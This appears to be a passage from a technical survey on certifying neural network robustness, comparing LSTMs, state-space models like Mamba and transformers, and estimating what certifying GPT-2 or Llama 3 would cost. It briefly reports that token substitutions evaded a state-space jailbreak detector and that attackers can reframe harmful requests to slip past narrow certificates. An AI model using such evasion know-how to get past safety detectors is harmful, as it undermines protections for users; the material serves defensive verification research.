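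Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, prove a certificate for one layer of linear attention in which a single key dominates. For each query, that key's weight must be at least ρ times the combined weight of all the others, throughout the perturbation set. It then receives at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the attention. If every input number may move by up to ε, the output vector at each position moves by at most

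$$\frac{2}{1+\rho}\, D + \left(1 + \frac{2}{1+\rho}\right) \varepsilon \sqrt{d}\, \lVert W_V \rVert,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between the dominant key's value vector and another one, $d$ is the length of a token's vector and $\lVert W_V \rVert$ is the most that the value matrix can stretch a vector. At ρ = 9, the dominant key gets at least 90% of the attention, and the first term is at most 0.2*D*. The prediction is safe if the original margin exceeds twice the largest resulting change in any class score.

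The proof doesn't use the recurrence, and the layer has no causal mask. Troxell and colleagues also build their networks so that one key dominates, to give verifiers test cases with known answers. A trained model that spreads its attention over many words would get a much weaker bound.

### State-space models with fixed updates

A state-space model also carries a fixed-size state, and in its simplest form it updates that state linearly:

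$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad s_t = C h_t + D u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the output. The matrices are the same at every step, so the verifier never multiplies two uncertain values.

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, certifies a small classifier of this kind with intervals. If every embedding coordinate can move by up to δ, the largest radius of the state's box satisfies

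$$r_t \le \lVert A \rVert r_{t-1} + \delta \lVert B \rVert,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. This is the recursion for a single recurrent unit again, with $\lVert A \rVert$ in place of $|w|$. If $\lVert A \rVert$ is below 1, the radius stays below $\delta \lVert B \rVert / (1 - \lVert A \rVert)$ for texts of any length.

The classifier labels online comments as toxic or not. Its state has eight numbers, and it reads at most 64 words. Thapliyal trained one version with a penalty that reduced $\lVert A \rVert$ to 0.999 and another without the penalty, for which $\lVert A \rVert$ ended at 1.091. Over 64 steps, the recursion gives a radius of about 62δ‖*B*‖ for the first and 2,900δ‖*B*‖ for the second. The next table gives the share of correctly classified comments that each version could certify.

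| δ | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

These radii are very small. The smallest is well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling of it, so the certificates don't generally cover even typing errors.

Thapliyal goes too far in calling the interval calculation exact and the condition $\lVert A \rVert < 1$ necessary for a bound that holds at every length. Suppose $A$ applies the 45-degree rotation from the earlier example and also shrinks the state by 10%. The absolute values in each row then sum to 1.27, so the box around an initial square grows to about 124 times its original width in 20 steps, while the true set shrinks to 12% of its original width. The condition determines whether this interval bound stays finite, but a network can be stable without meeting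 it.

In a linear model, the final score is a linear function of all the embeddings, so its exact range is the original score plus or minus δ times the sum of the absolute values of the function's coefficients. The verifier can compute this range directly, without a box at every step. A linear state-space model is therefore easier to certify than an LSTM, but much less expressive.

Thapliyal also built a detector for jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model comply with harmful requests. It has two state-space layers and takes token embeddings from Mamba-130M, a small language model, as input. The certificates don't cover this detector. An attacker with access to its weights could replace tokens to evade it on every direct request tested, and one who saw only its scores succeeded on 93% of them.

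In *LipSSM*, Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026) design stacked state-space layers with a built-in Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Multiplying separate bounds for each layer usually gives a loose overall bound, so they pass information between layers to get a tighter one. Such a bound certifies a prediction as robust when the classifier's margin is large enough for the chosen radius.

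### Mamba and input-dependent updates

Mamba, a state-space architecture for language models, computes part of its update rule from the input. This lets it retain some words and ignore others. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write the update of a single state number as

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)\, c_t, \qquad a_t = e^{-\lambda \Delta_t}, \qquad c_t = \frac{B_t u_t}{\lambda}.$$

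The decay rate λ is fixed, but the timescale $\Delta_t$ and the number $B_t$ depend on the input. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and new content, as in ARC-Tran's recurrence.

Input-dependent updates bring back products of uncertain values. The model multiplies $a_t$ by the old state and $B_t$ by $u_t$. To read out the updated state, it multiplies that state by $C_t$, which also depends on the input, and then by a gate. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) lists time-varying updates and elementwise products among the obstacles to a stability proof for a controller built on Mamba, and only outlines how a Lipschitz bound might be derived.

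Mamba still has one advantage over an LSTM, where wider bounds on the state also widen the bounds on the gates. In a Mamba layer, $a_t$ depends on the layer's input but not on $h_{t-1}$, so wider bounds on the state don't widen those on $a_t$.

Humphries and Midgley use the weighted average to bound the gap between two runs that start from the same state. Suppose their timescales differ by at most a factor of $e^{\rho}$ at every step, their new content differs by at most η, and the state and content of one run stay within [−*M*, *M*]. The gap is then never more than

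$$E = \eta + 2M(e^{\rho} - 1).$$

The proof rests on the fact that such a change in the timescale alters $a_t$ by at most $(e^{\rho} - 1)(1 - a_t)$. A step that lets in little new content therefore adds little error, and the gap satisfies

$$|h_t - \tilde h_t| \le a_t\, |h_{t-1} - \tilde h_{t-1}| + (1 - a_t) E.$$

If the gap is at most $E$ before a step, it is still at most $E$ afterwards. For $M = 1$, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.21 at any length. Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to 0.10, so for these values no bound based on the same quantities could be much more than twice as tight.

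To bound whole Mamba blocks, they trained two small models on one day of stock-market order data. One model restricted timescales to between 0.001 and 0.1. For this model, a bound that measured timescale changes by subtraction grew with sequence length. It was tighter than their bound for at most the first eight steps, and after 5,000 steps it was about 540 times as large.

Even the better bound was extremely loose for a whole block. The next table shows the ratio of the certified change to the largest change that random perturbations produced, at each stage of that model's first block.

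| Stage | Certified change ÷ largest sampled change |
|---|---|
| Input to the recurrence, $u_t$ | 8.2 |
| $B_t$ | 134 |
| New content, $c_t$ | 537 |
| State, $h_t$ | 15,400 |
| Readout | 324,000 |
| Output after the gate | 46,500,000 |

Random perturbations rarely find the worst case, so these ratios overstate the looseness. Gradient attacks found larger changes, but the certified changes in block outputs were still 306,000 to 3.2 million times as large. The largest factor in the table comes from the gate and the projection that follows it, while forming $c_t$ from $B_t$ and $u_t$ adds only a factor of four. The presence of a product in the update therefore does not reliably predict how much precision is lost.

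Much of this looseness comes from requiring the bound to hold around every possible input, but a robustness certificate needs a bound only around a given input. Humphries and Midgley also computed bounds around particular inputs. For perturbations of up to 0.0001, these were at most 12.7 times the change that attacks found. This is much more promising for certifying Mamba, although it covers only one block.

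They haven't combined the blocks into a certificate for a complete model, and they haven't certified a released language model. Their theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. At a perturbation of one millionth, the possible rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic exceeded the certified change for about half of the state numbers in one block and 61% of those in the other.

A fixed-size state doesn't make exact verification easy either. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, study whether any input can make a stacked state-space model produce a given answer. When input length is capped by a limit given in unary, the problem is NP-complete for both fixed and input-dependent updates. With unlimited length and precision, it is undecidable. This doesn't rule out bounds that hold at every length, because such bounds can leave some cases unsettled.

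For edited text, stacked one-way state-space layers meet the requirement that deep softmax decoders fail. Regardless of sequence length, each block in the order-data models carries 128 × 16 = 2,048 state numbers, plus the last three inputs to a short convolution. ARC's table could store boxes for these numbers at every layer and count edits as it does for an LSTM. This follows from the structure of the models, but neither Thapliyal nor Humphries and Midgley tested deletions or duplications, so it is unknown whether the bounds would be tight enough to certify anything.

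## Do measurements show that recurrent networks are easier to certify?

A fixed-size state lets a verifier reuse computation, but it doesn't guarantee tight bounds or short running times. Few experiments have certified recurrent networks and transformers on the same task, and those don't show that recurrent networks are easier to certify. Their results are also hard to interpret, because certified accuracy depends on the model, the verifier and the training.

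### Robustness, tightness and training

When a computer can enumerate the perturbation set, certified accuracy splits into two factors:

$$\text{certified accuracy} = \text{exhaustive accuracy} \times \text{provable share}.$$

Exhaustive accuracy measures how robust the model is. The provable share, which is the fraction of the model's robust predictions that the verifier can certify, measures how tight the bounds are. Training can change both the model's robustness and the tightness of the bounds.

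With up to two duplications and two synonym swaps, ARC training made the LSTM only about 1.2 times as robust, but it raised the provable share from about 1% to 92%.

The share of sentences certified as robust also depends on the verifier. When Zhang et al. compared ARC with POPQORN, ARC certified more sentences on the ARC-trained LSTM, while POPQORN certified more on the normally trained one.

When exhaustive accuracy isn't available, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy roughly indicates how tight the bounds are. Jia and colleagues tested three architectures, none of them a transformer, and this gap was small for all three after certified training. The LSTM therefore came last mainly because it was less robust.

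Certified radii from separate papers are even harder to compare. For Ko and colleagues' LSTMs, the average change found by an attack was 13 to 32 times the certified radius. For Shi and colleagues' transformers, the upper bound in the $\ell_2$ norm was 1.4 to 15 times the certified radius. The smaller ratios don't establish that the transformer bounds are tighter, because Ko and colleagues perturbed every step of an image, whereas Shi and colleagues perturbed one word and searched only for real words that changed the prediction.

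### Reading words in photographs

The most direct comparison comes from image recognition. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) certified three models that recognise a word in a photograph. The images were greyscale and measured 20 × 100 pixels, and every pixel could change by up to ε.

Two of the models use LSTMs. Both straighten curved or slanted text, extract features with five convolutional layers and pass these to an LSTM with 64 units. The CTC (connectionist temporal classification) model then predicts a symbol for each frame in a series, merges repeated symbols and removes blanks, so "ff-l-yy" becomes "fly". The attention model instead adds a second LSTM, which attends to the outputs of the first and produces the word one character at a time.

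The third model is a vision transformer with five layers. It cuts the image into 80 patches and predicts all the characters in parallel. It has about 700,000 parameters, compared with about 500,000 for each LSTM model.

The verifier uses linear relaxation with backward propagation for the CTC model, the attention model and the transformer. It takes its bounds for LSTM gates from Prover and its softmax bounds from Wei and colleagues. Shao and colleagues, like DeepT, also used the constraint that attention weights sum to one. They rewrote the weight with the widest range as one minus the sum of the others, which raised the certified share for the attention model and the transformer. This step does not apply to the CTC model, which has no softmax that needs bounding.

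The table shows the share of images certified, averaged over six datasets. The tests used the first 200 correctly classified images from each dataset. The table also includes a second transformer with six layers.

| ε | CTC model | Attention model | Transformer, 5 layers | Transformer, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96.8% | 90.7% | 96.9% | 92.5% |
| 0.003 | 72.7% | 59.8% | 71.2% | 61.1% |
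| 0.005 | 39.5% | 29.3% | 55.4% | 43.3% |

At the two smaller perturbations, the verifier certified almost the same percentage of images for the CTC model and the five-layer transformer. At ε = 0.005, the percentage was 16 points higher for the transformer. The difference was largest on street photographs, at 24.5 points. It was almost as large on pictures taken with Google Glass while the wearer moved, where the verifier certified 41% of images for the transformer and 18% for the CTC model.

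Depth also matters, since one extra layer was enough to change the ranking. The six-layer transformer had a lower certified share than the CTC model at the two smaller perturbations and was only four points ahead at the largest.

Certifying an image took on average 49 seconds for the CTC model, 92 seconds for the attention model and 14 seconds for the five-layer transformer. Shao and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the LSTM layers. They considered it infeasible to certify versions with more LSTM layers, although Ryou and colleagues had certified a four-layer LSTM for motion-sensor data.

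### Why the LSTMs fell behind

The task meets none of the conditions under which an LSTM saves work. The image has a fixed size, and no edit inserts or removes anything, so the verifier doesn't need an edit table. Every pixel can change, so the altered images don't share an unchanged beginning that the verifier could reuse.

The LSTM still has disadvantages. Each step multiplies uncertain gate values, and the errors accumulate over the steps. The transformer also multiplies uncertain values, but its number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the word.

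The results for long words support this explanation. The certified share dropped sharply for both LSTM models when the predicted word had more than nine characters, and the attention model did especially badly from eleven characters on. Longer words give an attacker more characters to change, so we would expect some decline in any model. But the transformer's share fell less, which suggests that the number of LSTM steps also contributed.

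The CTC model shows the same effect within single images. To certify a word, the verifier first lists the symbols each frame could take under perturbation. Shao and colleagues report that these lists grow from the first frame to the last, usually dramatically, because the bounds loosen as the LSTM unrolls.

However, besides their use of LSTMs or attention, the models differ in two ways that favour the transformer. Only the LSTM models have the straightening stage, which loosens the bounds before the LSTM begins because it multiplies uncertain pixel values by uncertain sampling weights. The transformer's layer normalization also omits the division that made certified radii so small in Shi and colleagues' tests.

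The CTC model has its own advantage, because some frames can change their symbol without changing the word. When Shao and colleagues kept only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.1, the CTC model had the highest share of certified predictions among the three models. They explain that its ambiguous frames lower the confidence without necessarily making the word less robust.

The models' training also differed. All three trained on attacked images, but the transformer had a period of normal training first. Raising the attack strength in training above about 0.05 for the LSTM models, or about 0.025 for the transformer, reduced accuracy and did little to increase the certified share.

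The paper doesn't report accuracy under attack, so we can't tell how much of the transformer's lead comes from tighter bounds and how much from a more robust model. The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that recurrent networks are generally easier to certify, but it doesn't establish that transformers generally are.

### ARC and ARC-Tran side by side

The ARC and ARC-Tran experiments both used SST2 and allowed up to two duplications and two synonym swaps. Both also report exhaustive accuracy, so we can separate the robustness of the networks from the tightness of the certified bounds.

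| Model and training | Accuracy on unaltered sentences | Exhaustive accuracy | Certified accuracy | Provable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, normal | 84.6% | 55.1% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Transformer, normal | 79.9% | 63.3% | 9.1% | 14% |
| LSTM, ARC | 80.2% | 64.0% | 58.7% | 92% |
| Transformer, ARC-Tran | 79.2% | 72.7% | 64.8% | 89% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the transformer has lower accuracy than the LSTM on unaltered sentences but higher exhaustive and certified accuracy. They conclude that transformers may be more robust than LSTMs or easier to verify.

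The comparison with the transformer used the LSTM's original certified accuracy of 55.4%, which Zhang later corrected to 58.7%. The correction reduces the transformer's lead from 9.4 points to 6.1. It also gives the LSTM the higher provable share after certified training, since the LSTM's share would be only 87% with the original figure, lower than the transformer's.

After certified training, the transformer's higher certified accuracy comes from greater robustness, not tighter bounds. With normal training, its exhaustive accuracy was already 8.2 points higher than the LSTM's, and certified training widened the lead only to 8.7 points. Among the normally trained models, the transformer's bounds were tighter, though the verifiers could certify few predictions for either model.

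Several differences between the experiments could explain these results. The transformer has only one attention layer, so each earlier word affects the output through a single weighted average, whereas in the LSTM the effect of an edit passes through every later step. A simpler model can be easier to certify whether or not it uses attention. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the bag-of-words model also had a higher certified accuracy than the LSTM.

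The verifiers also bound each step differently. ARC multiplies the end points of the gate intervals, while ARC-Tran intersects two versions of its weighted average. Zhang et al. used an LSTM with 100 units and tuned the weight on the worst-case loss. The ARC-Tran paper doesn't report the transformer's width or its training settings, so we can't check whether the models had similar capacity or were tuned similarly.

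The normally trained transformer was also 4.7 points less accurate than the LSTM. This matters because a classifier that ignores some of the detail in a sentence may lose accuracy and gain robustness. A fairer comparison would first match the models' accuracy on unaltered sentences.

Zhang and colleagues also cite similar results from *Text-CRS*, a method based on randomized smoothing. Smoothing doesn't propagate bounds through the network, so those results may support the claim that transformers are more robust, but they can't show that bound propagation is tighter for transformers.

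### Exact verification of small transformers

Exact verification keeps loose bounds from affecting the comparison, but it is feasible only for very small networks. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, used it to compare transformers with plain feed-forward networks. The networks received 14 measurements, such as speed and distance to the lane centre, at each of ten time steps and predicted whether a car was about to leave its lane.

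Their transformers replace softmax with sparsemax, which turns scores into weights by subtracting a threshold and setting negative results to zero:

$$a_i = \max(s_i - \tau, 0).$$

The threshold τ makes the weights sum to one. Scores of 0.5 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, while scores of 1.5 and 0 give weights of 1 and 0. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so a solver can represent it exactly with binary variables. The products in attention become quadratic constraints.

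The solver then searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Liao and colleagues allowed changes only to the last time step and measured them in the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. In the first comparison, the transformer classified 98.3% of test cases correctly and the feed-forward network 97.5%. On 60 inputs that both classified correctly, the transformer was more robust on 26, less robust on 32 and tied on two. Two equally robust networks would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time, so the result doesn't show that either network is more robust.

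A second test used five networks of each kind and 20 inputs per network. At a radius of 0.01, the feed-forward networks were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69. In the other 31 transformer cases, the smallest harmful change averaged 0.0041. Loose bounds can't explain this difference, so the transformers were less robust in this test.

Liao and colleagues didn't test recurrent networks, so these findings don't show how transformers compare with them. The findings also cover only one dataset and networks of about 1,600 neurons, with simplified layer normalization. Even at this small scale, finding the smallest harmful change for a transformer took almost four minutes on average with the best combination of speed-ups. The tests do show that a transformer can be more accurate but less robust than a simpler network, so neither property reliably predicts the other.

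No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared recurrent networks and transformers on the same data, with the same perturbation set and training, and with bounds of similar quality. Recent work on transformer verifiers usually compares them with earlier transformer verifiers. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested only transformers.

### Where recurrent networks have an advantage

Xu et al. showed in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) that, for both LSTMs and transformers, linear relaxation can account for a limit on the number of synonym substitutions. With plain interval propagation, they had to assume for both architectures that every word could change at once.

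Recurrence matters more for insertions, deletions and duplications. ARC's table can handle these edits in an LSTM with any number of one-way layers, while ARC-Tran, the comparable method for softmax attention, can handle them in only one layer.

Recurrent networks are easier to certify when edits change a sentence's length and the network's state contains everything that later steps need from the earlier words. They are faster to certify in this case because many edited sentences can share the same computation. Without this sharing, as in text recognition, an LSTM can take longer to certify than a transformer and have a smaller share of its inputs certified. The measurements don't show that recurrent networks generally have tighter bounds or are faster to certify.

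## What certifying a large language model would require

For a classifier, robustness means that one label stays the same. A language model generates its answer as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), each from a large vocabulary, so a certificate has to specify which changes in the answer count as a failure.

### Properties of generated text

Let $P$ be the perturbation set of a prompt $x_0$, and let $y(x) = (y_1(x), \ldots, y_L(x))$ be the model's answer to a prompt $x$. Suppose the model generates greedily, always picking the token with the highest score, so the prompt determines the answer. The table gives three properties that a verifier might try to prove.

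| Property | Condition for every $x$ in $P$ |
|---|---|
| Next-token stability | $y_1(x) = y_1(x_0)$ |
| Answer stability | $y_i(x) = y_i(x_0)$ for $i = 1, \ldots, L$ |
| Validity | $y(x) \notin \Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is a set of forbidden answers |

The terms stability and validity come from *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026), which defines them for attacks on the training data, but the definitions also apply to edited prompts. One of its examples is a laboratory instruction, where changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 matters, so the exact wording should stay the same. Another is advice on cleaning a kitchen, where the answer may begin with "You" or "To" but must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

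If the original answer is allowed, answer stability implies validity. The reverse doesn't hold, because the model may switch between different allowed answers. Stability also doesn't guarantee quality, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to every prompt is stable.

To issue a valid certificate, a verifier needs a way to recognise forbidden answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses an oracle, which can be a list of banned tokens, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Every continuation of a forbidden answer must also be forbidden, so the verifier can stop as soon as a partial answer is forbidden. This rule suits harms that later text can't undo, such as a payment to the wrong account. It is less suitable for an answer that quotes a dangerous claim in order to refute it. If the oracle is a classifier, its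 mistakes also carry over to the certificate.

### Certifying greedy generation step by step

Let $z_w(x, c)$ be the score of token $w$ after the prompt $x$ and the partial answer $c$. To certify the $i$-th token, a verifier has to show that

$$\min_{x \in P} \left[ z_{y_i}(x, y_{<i}) - z_w(x, y_{<i}) \right] > 0 \quad \text{for every } w \ne y_i,$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already certified. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each step involves 50,256 comparisons, and an answer of 20 tokens involves about a million.

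Backward propagation needs a separate set of coefficients for each comparison between output scores, so with this many outputs it loses the advantage it has for sentiment classifiers. A forward method can bound the model's final vector once and use those bounds for every comparison, because each score difference is a fixed linear function of that vector.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reduces the work by comparing only the 20 highest-scoring tokens directly and using a cruder bound for the other 50,237. In its tests on GPT-2 small at a radius of 0.002, the direct comparison succeeded on 45 of 50 inputs, but only 20 inputs passed when the cruder bound was included. These results rely on sampled error estimates, so they aren't strict proofs, but they suggest that tokens the model would hardly ever choose can prevent a certificate.

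The steps combine by induction. If the first token is the same for every prompt in $P$, the second step needs to cover only one partial answer, and so on. The induction stops at the first step that fails. Ghitu and Wicker point out that a certificate for a later token is unsound if it assumes that earlier tokens are fixed when an attacker can change them.

### When a step has several possible tokens

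Suppose the score of "good" lies between 6.1 and 7.0, the score of "great" lies between 6.6 and 6.9, and every other token scores at most 6.0. These bounds rule out the other tokens but don't determine which of the two scores higher. The verifier can't prove stability from them, but it may still prove validity by following both continuations.

With two possible tokens at each of 20 steps, there are 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible answers. If the verifier could not rule out any tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, there would be about 10<sup>94</sup> possible answers.

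Some of these branches exist only because the bounds are loose. To remove them, a verifier can use the choice of token to narrow the set of prompts each branch must cover. The "good" branch needs to cover only the prompts for which "good" scores at least as high as "great". Linear relaxation turns this requirement into a linear condition on the prompt's embeddings, which shrinks the set for later steps. α,β-CROWN uses the same idea when it splits a problem by the sign of a ReLU's input.

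A verifier could also merge the branches by putting "good" and "great" in one box. Then 20 steps would need only 20 analyses. But, like ARC's merged lists of keys and values, the boxes would cover every combination of tokens, including combinations that no prompt produces.

Validity is easier to certify than stability at a single step. If $\Lambda$ contains every answer with a banned token, a step is safe as long as some allowed token always outscores all the banned ones. It doesn't matter whether "good" or "great" scores highest. Over many steps validity can be harder to certify, because the verifier has to follow every allowed token that might score highest, whereas a stable answer has only one branch.

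### Sampled answers

Chatbots usually sample tokens from the softmax of the scores instead of always taking the highest. In exact arithmetic, the softmax gives every token a positive probability. Unless the model cuts off unlikely tokens, it can therefore produce any forbidden answer, and the property has to limit the probability instead:

$$\max_{x \in P} \Pr\left[\, y \in \Lambda \mid x \,\right] \le \delta.$$

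Bounds on the scores give bounds on this probability. Suppose no score moves by more than η from its value for the original prompt. The softmax numerator then grows by a factor of at most $e^{\eta}$ and the denominator shrinks by at most the same factor, so each token's probability rises by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$, and the probability of an $L$-token answer by at most $e^{2\eta L}$. For η = 0.05 and $L$ = 20, this factor is 7.4, so an answer with probability 0.001 for the original prompt can't exceed 0.0074 for any altered one. But the bound η has to hold after every partial answer the model might write, and a verifier can't check them all one by one.

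The problem is simpler for a single fixed prompt, because a program can compute the probability of each partial answer by running the model. *BEAVER* (2025) explores the tree of possible answers in this way to bound the probability that the model's answer meets the requirement. The bounds apply only to that prompt. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished answers that meet the requirement, and the upper bound adds the probability of all unresolved branches. If 90% of the probability belongs to acceptable answers, 1% to unacceptable ones and 9% to unresolved branches, the true figure lies between 90% and 99%.

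If the program also fixes the random numbers, sampling is equivalent to adding a fixed amount to each score and picking the highest. The step-by-step method for greedy generation then applies, but its certificate covers only that one draw of random numbers.

### What the causal mask saves

In a causal decoder, new tokens don't change the vectors at earlier positions, so a verifier can bound the prompt's keys and values once and reuse those bounds for every answer token. For a 100-token prompt and a 20-token answer, it has to bound 119 positions, 100 for the prompt and 19 for the first 19 answer tokens, which the model reads back as input. With two-way attention, each new token would change the vectors at every position, so the verifier would have to recompute all the bounds each time, for a total of 100 + 101 + … + 119 = 2,190 positions.

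Answers that begin the same way can also share bounds up to the point where they diverge. But if edits change the prompt's length, the answer starts at a different position, and the verifier needs either separate bounds for each possible length or wider bounds that cover them all.

Reusing bounds requires storing them. GPT-2 small's key-value cache contains 18,432 numbers per token, so interval bounds for 100 tokens take about 15 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Linear bounds need more memory because they store a coefficient for every perturbed embedding coordinate. They take up to 11 gigabytes if one token may vary. If all 100 may vary, they take about 570 gigabytes, even though the causal mask removes about half of the coefficients.

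The causal mask doesn't simplify the computation at a new position, because the last token still attends to the whole context through a softmax and its vector passes through every layer, including the divisions in layer normalization. Each attention score also sums more products when the vectors are wider.

Many recent models add another set of products through gated feed-forward layers, which compute

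$$W_d \left( s(W_g h) \odot W_u h \right),$$

where $s$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Both factors depend on the same vector $h$. If $h$ is a single number in [−1, 1], both weights inside the brackets are 1 and $s$ is ReLU, the true product lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers with 14,336 such products each, or 458,752 per token. GPT-2 has plain feed-forward layers and avoids this difficulty.

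### A cost estimate for GPT-2 and Llama 3

The published dimensions of the two models allow a rough estimate of the time needed to bound the scores for one next token. It rests on these assumptions:

- The prompt has 100 tokens, all of which may vary, and edits don't change its length.
- The verifier uses backward linear relaxation, with a separate pass for every value that enters a feed-forward nonlinearity or gate product. Cheaper methods supply all the other ranges at no cost.
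- A pass takes two operations per weight and position, as running the model does, and the attention products add nothing.
- Passes cross half the layers on average and, because of the mask, half the positions. Lower and upper bounds need separate passes.
- One graphics processor sustains 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 32 |
| Length of each token's vector | 768 | 4,096 |
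| Weights in the layers | 85 million | 7 billion |
| Values to bound, per token and layer | 3,072 | 28,672 |
| Values to bound in total | 3.7 million | 92 million |
| Operations per value | 8.5 billion | 700 billion |
| Total operations | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Time | 5 minutes | 7 days |

Both the number of values and the time per pass grow with the length of the prompt, so the total time grows with the square of that length. At 1,000 tokens, the estimate rises to about 9 hours for GPT-2 small and two years for Llama 3 8B. Optimising the bounds, which multiplied the running time by at least 65 in Liu and colleagues' tests, would take more than a year for Llama even at 100 tokens. If only one token could vary, Shi and colleagues' mixed method would take much less time.

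Memory is another constraint. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, the coefficients that link the feed-forward values at the last position to the vectors at all 100 positions take 94 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic, compared with 32 gigabytes for all the model's weights. A verifier can process the coefficients in smaller batches or spread them over several processors.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tested ways of spreading this work. For $d$ layers of width $h$ with $C$ coefficient matrices in memory at once, they estimate the peak on a single processor as $(d + C)h^2$ numbers. Splitting only the weights over $K$ processors lowers it to

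$$\left( \frac{d}{K} + 1 + C \right) h^2$$

on each. The term $C$ stays the same, so this helps little when coefficients take up most of the memory. With two processors, it reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide feed-forward networks and left the bounds unchanged.

Splitting the coefficients as well almost halved peak memory, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But to limit communication between the processors, the program replaced some of the inner linear bounds with intervals, which moved the final bounds by up to 792 in a six-layer network with 256 units per layer. Extra hardware can therefore solve the memory problem and still leave the bounds too loose to prove anything.

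### Why small models are a poor guide

The certified radius of Shi and colleagues' Yelp models fell to 0.072 at three layers. At 32 layers, it would be about 10<sup>−10</sup> if it halved with every further layer, or about 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> if it fell by a third each time. Three measurements are too few to tell these rates apart. The models were also trained from scratch, with simplified normalization, so their weights may amplify errors quite differently from those of a large pre-trained model.

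*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* provides some evidence from larger models. The table compares the share of cases in which an attention head's most-attended token provably stays the same with the share in which a search found no change.

| Model and layer | Radius | Paper's method | CROWN | Intervals | Search | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, layer 2 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% | 0.7 s |
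| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2 small, layer 2 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |

Neither the running time nor the ranking of the methods carried over from one model size to the next. CROWN certified far more than interval bounds on BERT-tiny, but less on GPT-2. The paper's method took more than 100 times as long on GPT-2 medium as on GPT-2 small, although the vectors in medium have only a third more entries. The gap between its results and the search's also widened from 30 to 50 points, even though the radius was half as large. The paper's figures for second layers again depend on sampled error estimates, so strict proofs would probably do worse.

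### The dispute over whether to pursue certificates

Critics expect the bounds for a large model to be vacuous, meaning so wide that they allow any answer. Interval bounds are already very wide for tiny models, and tighter methods quickly come to require a lot of computation.

Another objection is that rounding errors can change the model's output. Large models often run in 8-bit or 16-bit precision, and the order in which a processor adds numbers can vary, which affects the rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If two tokens have scores in that range and a certified margin of 0.01, rounding could decide which one scores higher. Allowing for the worst rounding error in every operation would widen the bounds further. A proof that assumes rounding errors are harmless does not cover the system as it actually runs, though the assumption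 is often reasonable.

Critics also doubt that small perturbation sets cover the prompts that matter. Someone trying to obtain a harmful answer can rewrite the whole request or hide it in a story. A certificate for synonym swaps covers neither, and the radii in the GPT-2 tests were too small to include even one replaced token. A certificate that allowed an attacker to append any 20 tokens would cover more attacks, but its perturbation set would contain about 10<sup>94</sup> prompts.

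Defenders of certificates suggest proving narrower properties. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of an assistant that transfers money through a banking tool. A certificate might guarantee only that the recipient's account number stays the same whatever appears in an unrelated part of a message. This reduces the number of tokens to certify and gives the perturbation set a clear purpose. However, the verifier still has to propagate bounds through the whole model, so a narrow property doesn't make the bounds tighter.

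Certified training tightens the bounds, as it did for the LSTM and the one-layer decoder, but both were small sentiment classifiers. It also slows training and can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, and a developer of a large model would be reluctant to accept either drawback.

Certifying parts of a model is more practical. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* examined two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had identified as detecting repeated tokens. At a radius of 0.001, it certified that one head kept attending most to the same token on 95% of 60 prompts, but it could not certify this on any prompt for the other head. On the unaltered prompts, the second head attended to the expected token in only 36 cases, while the first did so in all 60. These first-layer results don't depend on sampling, but they don't guarantee that the model's answer will stay the same, because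 later layers can still respond to other changes.

Some defenders would have the large model write a small program or control policy with a proof that it is safe, instead of certifying the model itself. A separate checker would verify the proof before the program or policy runs. Critics reply that requiring this for every dangerous use would make such systems uncompetitive.

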